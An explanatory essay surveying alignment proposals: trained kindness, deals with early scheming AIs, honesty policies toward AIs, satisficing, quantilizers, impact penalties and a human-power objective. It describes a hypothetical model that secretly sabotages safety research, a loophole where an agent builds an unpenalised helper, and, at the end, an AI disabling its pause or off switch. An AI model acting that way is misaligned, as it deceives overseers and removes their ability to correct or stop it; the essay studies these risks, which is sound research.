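While people train and supervise an AI, it has good reason to be kind to them. If that were its only reason, its kindness would end when it stopped needing them, but training might instead lead the AI to value kindness for its own sake.

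Something like this seems to have happened to us. Yudkowsky has listed about ten circumstances that may have made humans kind, including the need to trade favours and our habit of using empathy to predict what others will do. These made kindness useful to our ancestors, yet people now care about strangers and animals who will never repay them. Yudkowsky takes the length of the list as a sign that kindness was an unlikely accident. Christiano concludes the opposite, because if many things can each make a mind kinder, other minds will probably have some of them. AI systems learn to imitate people, who are often kind, and their developers reward them for behaving well.

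Human kindness, however, evolved before people were clever enough to notice every case in which it didn't benefit them. Developers keep training AI systems as they become more intelligent, so training could remove kindness in exactly those cases. Christiano granted that this would eventually happen if an AI trained for long enough on tasks where kindness was a serious disadvantage. Whether an AI's concern for people lasts may therefore depend partly on what companies train it to do, and an AI that learns mostly by outbidding and outmanoeuvring people would be unlikely to keep it.

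An AI that already cared about people would have reason to protect that value when it began to redesign itself, as it would any other final goal. One commenter doubted that this would help us much, because an AI might think carefully about its values, approve of every step and still reach a conclusion that horrified us.

The models that protected other models at the expense of their assigned tasks are some evidence that an AI can learn to protect things that aren't useful to it. But those models were still under human control, and the same training that produced their concern for other models could have changed it again.

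### Deals with an AI that can't win

People could also try to bargain while they still have something to offer. In Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* (2025), Julian Stastny, Olli Järviniemi and Buck Shlegeris imagine an AI company in March 2028 whose best model secretly wants power. The model knows that a takeover attempt would fail, so it mostly does its job but sabotages safety research when nobody is likely to notice. In December, the company introduces a more capable model, which eventually takes over. The first model gains nothing from this unless its successor shares its goals or chooses to reward it.

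Stastny and colleagues think the company should have offered the first model a deal. The model would reveal that it had been scheming, stop its sabotage and report the security holes it had found. In return, the company would give money to a foundation that represented the model's interests. Most of the money would stay in escrow until people could check that the model had kept its side of the deal.

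For a rough idea of when a deal would benefit both sides, suppose that people have a 60% chance of keeping control of the future without the AI's help and an 80% chance with it. They would then gain from any deal that gave the AI less than a quarter of the resources they ended up controlling. Suppose also that the AI gives up its chance of taking over if it accepts, and that it values resources in proportion to their amount. The table shows the smallest share it should accept.

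| The AI's own chance of taking over | If it is sure people will pay | If it thinks there is a 50% chance | If it thinks there is a 10% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.3% | 2.5% | 12.5% |
| 5% | 6.3% | 12.5% | 62.5% |
| 30% | 37.5% | 75% | more than everything |

A deal is possible with a weak AI even if it hardly trusts people, but not with an AI that has a 30% chance of taking over, even if that AI trusts people completely. Stastny and colleagues therefore focus on AIs with less than about a 1% chance of gaining significant control over the future.

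AIs whose wants are easy to satisfy would accept much less. One commenter on the Alignment Forum version thought the case for making deals with such AIs was extremely strong, since they would need only a tiny fraction of all future resources. But *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* suggests that if satisfying an AI takes almost nothing, it may be wrong to withhold what it wants, and once people have given it that without asking for anything in return, they have less to bargain with.

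The same post points out that an AI company can't promise a share of the future on behalf of humanity. It could offer money or computing power, but those may be worth far less to an ambitious AI. There may also be little time to make a deal. If progress is fast enough, the company could see no need to bargain with one model because it is so easy to control, then find that the next is too powerful to accept a deal.

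### Who would make either side pay?

An AI has good reason to doubt human promises. Developers control what it sees and remembers, and they regularly test it with invented situations, so an offer of payment for admitting to bad behaviour could easily be another test. Lukas Finnveden's *Being honest with AIs* (Redwood Research, 2025) suggests three policies that might help.

Companies could refuse to deceive AIs about deals, or to test them in fake situations that closely resemble a deal. They could also promise never to lie to an AI when a special phrase appears, and block ordinary users from entering that phrase. They could promise to compensate any AI that harmed its own interests by helping people, even if somebody had misled it. To do so, they would save the model and its records until they could work out what they owed.

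Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* notes that such a policy works only if the AI believes the company has adopted it. Convincing the AI gets harder as researchers become better at giving AIs false beliefs, which they can already do by training a model on tens of thousands of invented documents.

Even an AI that believed the promise was sincere might wonder who would enforce it. If people pay it by putting money in a bank account and giving it the password, they can still close the account. By the time the payment from escrow falls due, the AI will probably be obsolete and of no use to people, so it will depend on them much as people would depend on a superintelligence that had no use for them. Independent trustees, legal rights for AIs, and people's sense that breaking the promise would be wrong could all help. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading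 with early misaligned AIs* recommends avoiding the problem where possible by making payments that the AI can check and use at once and that nobody can take back.

People have the same trouble with promises from an AI. They can immediately check whether it has reported a real security hole, but if it promises not to attempt a takeover, they may not find out for years whether it meant it. Redwood Research hopes that later tools will reveal what the AI intended, and notes that a delayed payment gives the AI a stake in people staying in control. This is a good incentive for an AI that couldn't take over anyway, but a weak one if the same AI later became almost certain to succeed at a takeover.

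So early deals would do little to restrain an AI that had already become powerful and no longer needed people. But they could make people less likely to build such an AI, or give them earlier warning that they were about to build one.

### Wanting less

Another approach is to give an AI limited goals. The economist Herbert Simon used the word "satisficing" for accepting any option that is good enough instead of looking for the best. A satisficing AI that needed ten paperclips could make them and stop.

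But a more capable agent knows more ways to do well enough. A weak agent might know five plans for making ten paperclips, all involving bending wire. A stronger one might know a thousand, including several that begin with taking over a wire factory, and its goal gives it no reason to prefer the first five.

Jessica Taylor proposed a more careful kind of agent in *Quantilizers* (2016). It starts with the actions that a person might take, ranks them by how well they achieve the goal, and picks one at random from the top fraction q. Its chance of causing a disaster is at most 1/q times the person's. If a person would cause a disaster in one in a million cases and the agent picks from the best 1% of actions, the agent's risk is at most one in ten thousand.

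This guarantee is attractive because designers don't have to foresee what the disaster would be. But designers who want better results might have the agent pick from the best ten-thousandth of actions, which would raise the limit to one in a hundred. The guarantee is also weaker if the people whose actions the agent starts from do dangerous things, and some people's daily work is trying to build more powerful AIs.

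Risk aversion would make an AI more willing to accept a safe offer instead of fighting for all resources. Suppose an AI values resources by the square root of their amount and would get nothing if it fought and lost. With a 10% chance of winning everything, it would accept a guaranteed 1% of all resources, while an AI that valued resources in proportion to their amount would require 10%. The risk-averse AI would require 25% if its chance of winning were 50%, and 81% if it were 90%. A small share could therefore be enough to keep the peace while the AI is weak, but risk aversion lowers the required share by a smaller proportion as the AI becomes surer of winning.

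Low-impact designs instead penalise an AI for changing the world too much. Attainable utility preservation, a method developed by Alexander Turner and colleagues, gives an agent a set of other goals and penalises each action by how much it changes the agent's ability to achieve them, compared with doing nothing. If seizing a factory would earn the agent 10 points on its task but lose it 50 because the factory made it much better at achieving the other goals, it should leave the factory alone. The penalty discourages the agent from gaining the general-purpose power that makes an AI dangerous.

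Stuart Armstrong found a loophole in penalizing an agent for becoming better at achieving its other goals. The agent can build a powerful helper that will do the assigned task but refuse the agent's other requests. This hardly improves the agent's ability to achieve its other goals, so the penalty is small, but it doesn't cover the helper. Satisficing agents have the same loophole. An AI that is bad at engineering couldn't use it, but the danger grows with the AI's skill, and nobody has found a reliable way to make a limit cover everything an AI creates.

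### Fetching the cocoa

John Wentworth and David Lorell suggest a different source of restraint in *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing Than Terminal Goals* (2025). Someone whose only final goal is to bake a cake doesn't mind if the oven melts ten minutes after the cake is done. Someone fetching cocoa for the cake has to be more careful, because smashing the eggs on the way to the cupboard would still let them get the cocoa but would ruin the plan to bake the cake.

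An AI could treat every task as part of a larger plan in this way and avoid interfering with the other parts. It might not need to know the plan, because nearly any plan in a kitchen goes better with a working oven and clean bowls. Instrumental convergence, which usually gives an agent a reason to take widely useful things for itself, would then give it a reason to leave them in good condition for others.

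A goal of this kind is also easier to give up. If you sell apple pies only to make money and people stop buying them, you have no reason to defend your pie business. An AI that pursued its task only as a means to something else might let people change the task.

An AI working to further people's plans has reason to protect what they need even when it doesn't need them, whereas people are safe from an AI pursuing its own plan only while they are useful to it. But part of the AI's caution may come from not knowing exactly what people's plans require. A cook who isn't sure how many eggs a cake needs will leave them all alone, while one who knows it needs two may use up the rest. A more capable AI would be better at predicting what people's plans require, so it might leave less untouched, and any mistake about what people wanted would matter more. Designers would also still have to get the AI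 to treat its task as part of people's plans rather than its own.

### Keeping people's options open

*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) proposes giving an AI the goal of increasing people's power, meaning their ability to achieve a wide range of possible goals. The AI wouldn't try to find out what anyone wants, because people change their minds and it could easily guess wrong.

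For each person and each goal in a long list, the AI estimates V, the chance that the person would achieve the goal if they tried. This takes into account how other people behave and the mistakes the person is likely to make. It then adds up the squares:

X = V₁² + V₂² + V₃² + …

The person's power, in bits, is log₂ X. Someone who can achieve any one of eight goals for certain has 3 bits. Squaring the chances gives more weight to outcomes the person can reliably achieve. A choice between two certain outcomes gives 1 bit of power, but a choice between two coin tosses gives a 50% chance at each of four outcomes, so X is 4 × 0.5² = 1 and the power is 0 bits.

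The next step combines everyone's power into a single score for the AI:

U = −(1/X₁ + 1/X₂ + 1/X₃ + …)^1.1

The AI tries to keep this score high over time, giving somewhat less weight to later moments. The exponent of 1.1 discourages it from reducing people's power at one time to increase it at another. The AI also chooses better actions more often, but not always the best one, which makes it less likely to push a flaw in the measure to extremes.

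Dividing by X protects people with few options. If two people have two options each, the sum in the brackets is 1. Leaving one person with a single option and giving the other a million would raise the sum to 1.000001, which makes the score worse. Heitzig and Potham show that no gain to one other person who already has at least two options can make up for leaving someone with only one.

However, small gains to many people can outweigh the loss of one person's last choice. If a million people went from 1,000 options to 1,001, the sum would fall by about 1, while reducing one person from two options to one would raise it by only a half. The formula also gives a lower score whenever the population grows, because each extra person adds to the sum. An AI that could influence how many people were born would need a further rule, and Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that population could pose problems.

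They tested the idea in a small grid world where a locked door stood between a simulated person and their goal. The robot didn't know the goal, but in all five training runs it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way.

Heitzig and Potham also worked out what such an AI would do in several simple situations. It would avoid offering people more options than they could handle. The best number is about

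e^β − 1,

where β measures how reliably the person picks the option they want. That gives 19 options if β is 3 and 147 if it is 5. The AI would also ask for confirmation before acting on a command. In one example with a patient person who makes mistakes 10% of the time, it asks twice and then obeys.

This objective has an advantage over relying on people's usefulness to keep them safe, because the AI would value the options of someone who could do nothing for it. It would also count gradual disempowerment as a loss, even if no single step looked harmful. But the test involved one robot and one person in a tiny world, and Heitzig and Potham call for independent researchers to look for ways the approach could fail.

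Some of these problems could get worse as the AI becomes more capable. It might make scientific discoveries that only it could understand, and so gain more power than the people it was helping. It might also deceive people about each other's intentions if that would get them to cooperate.

Its treatment of an off switch is more worrying. The AI would normally let people pause it. But destroying it would permanently deprive them of its help, so it would disable a button that did this unless it thought they were very unlikely to press it. If it considered itself helpful enough, it might disable the pause button too. A more capable AI could do more to expand people's options, so it would have a stronger reason to take away their option to switch it off.
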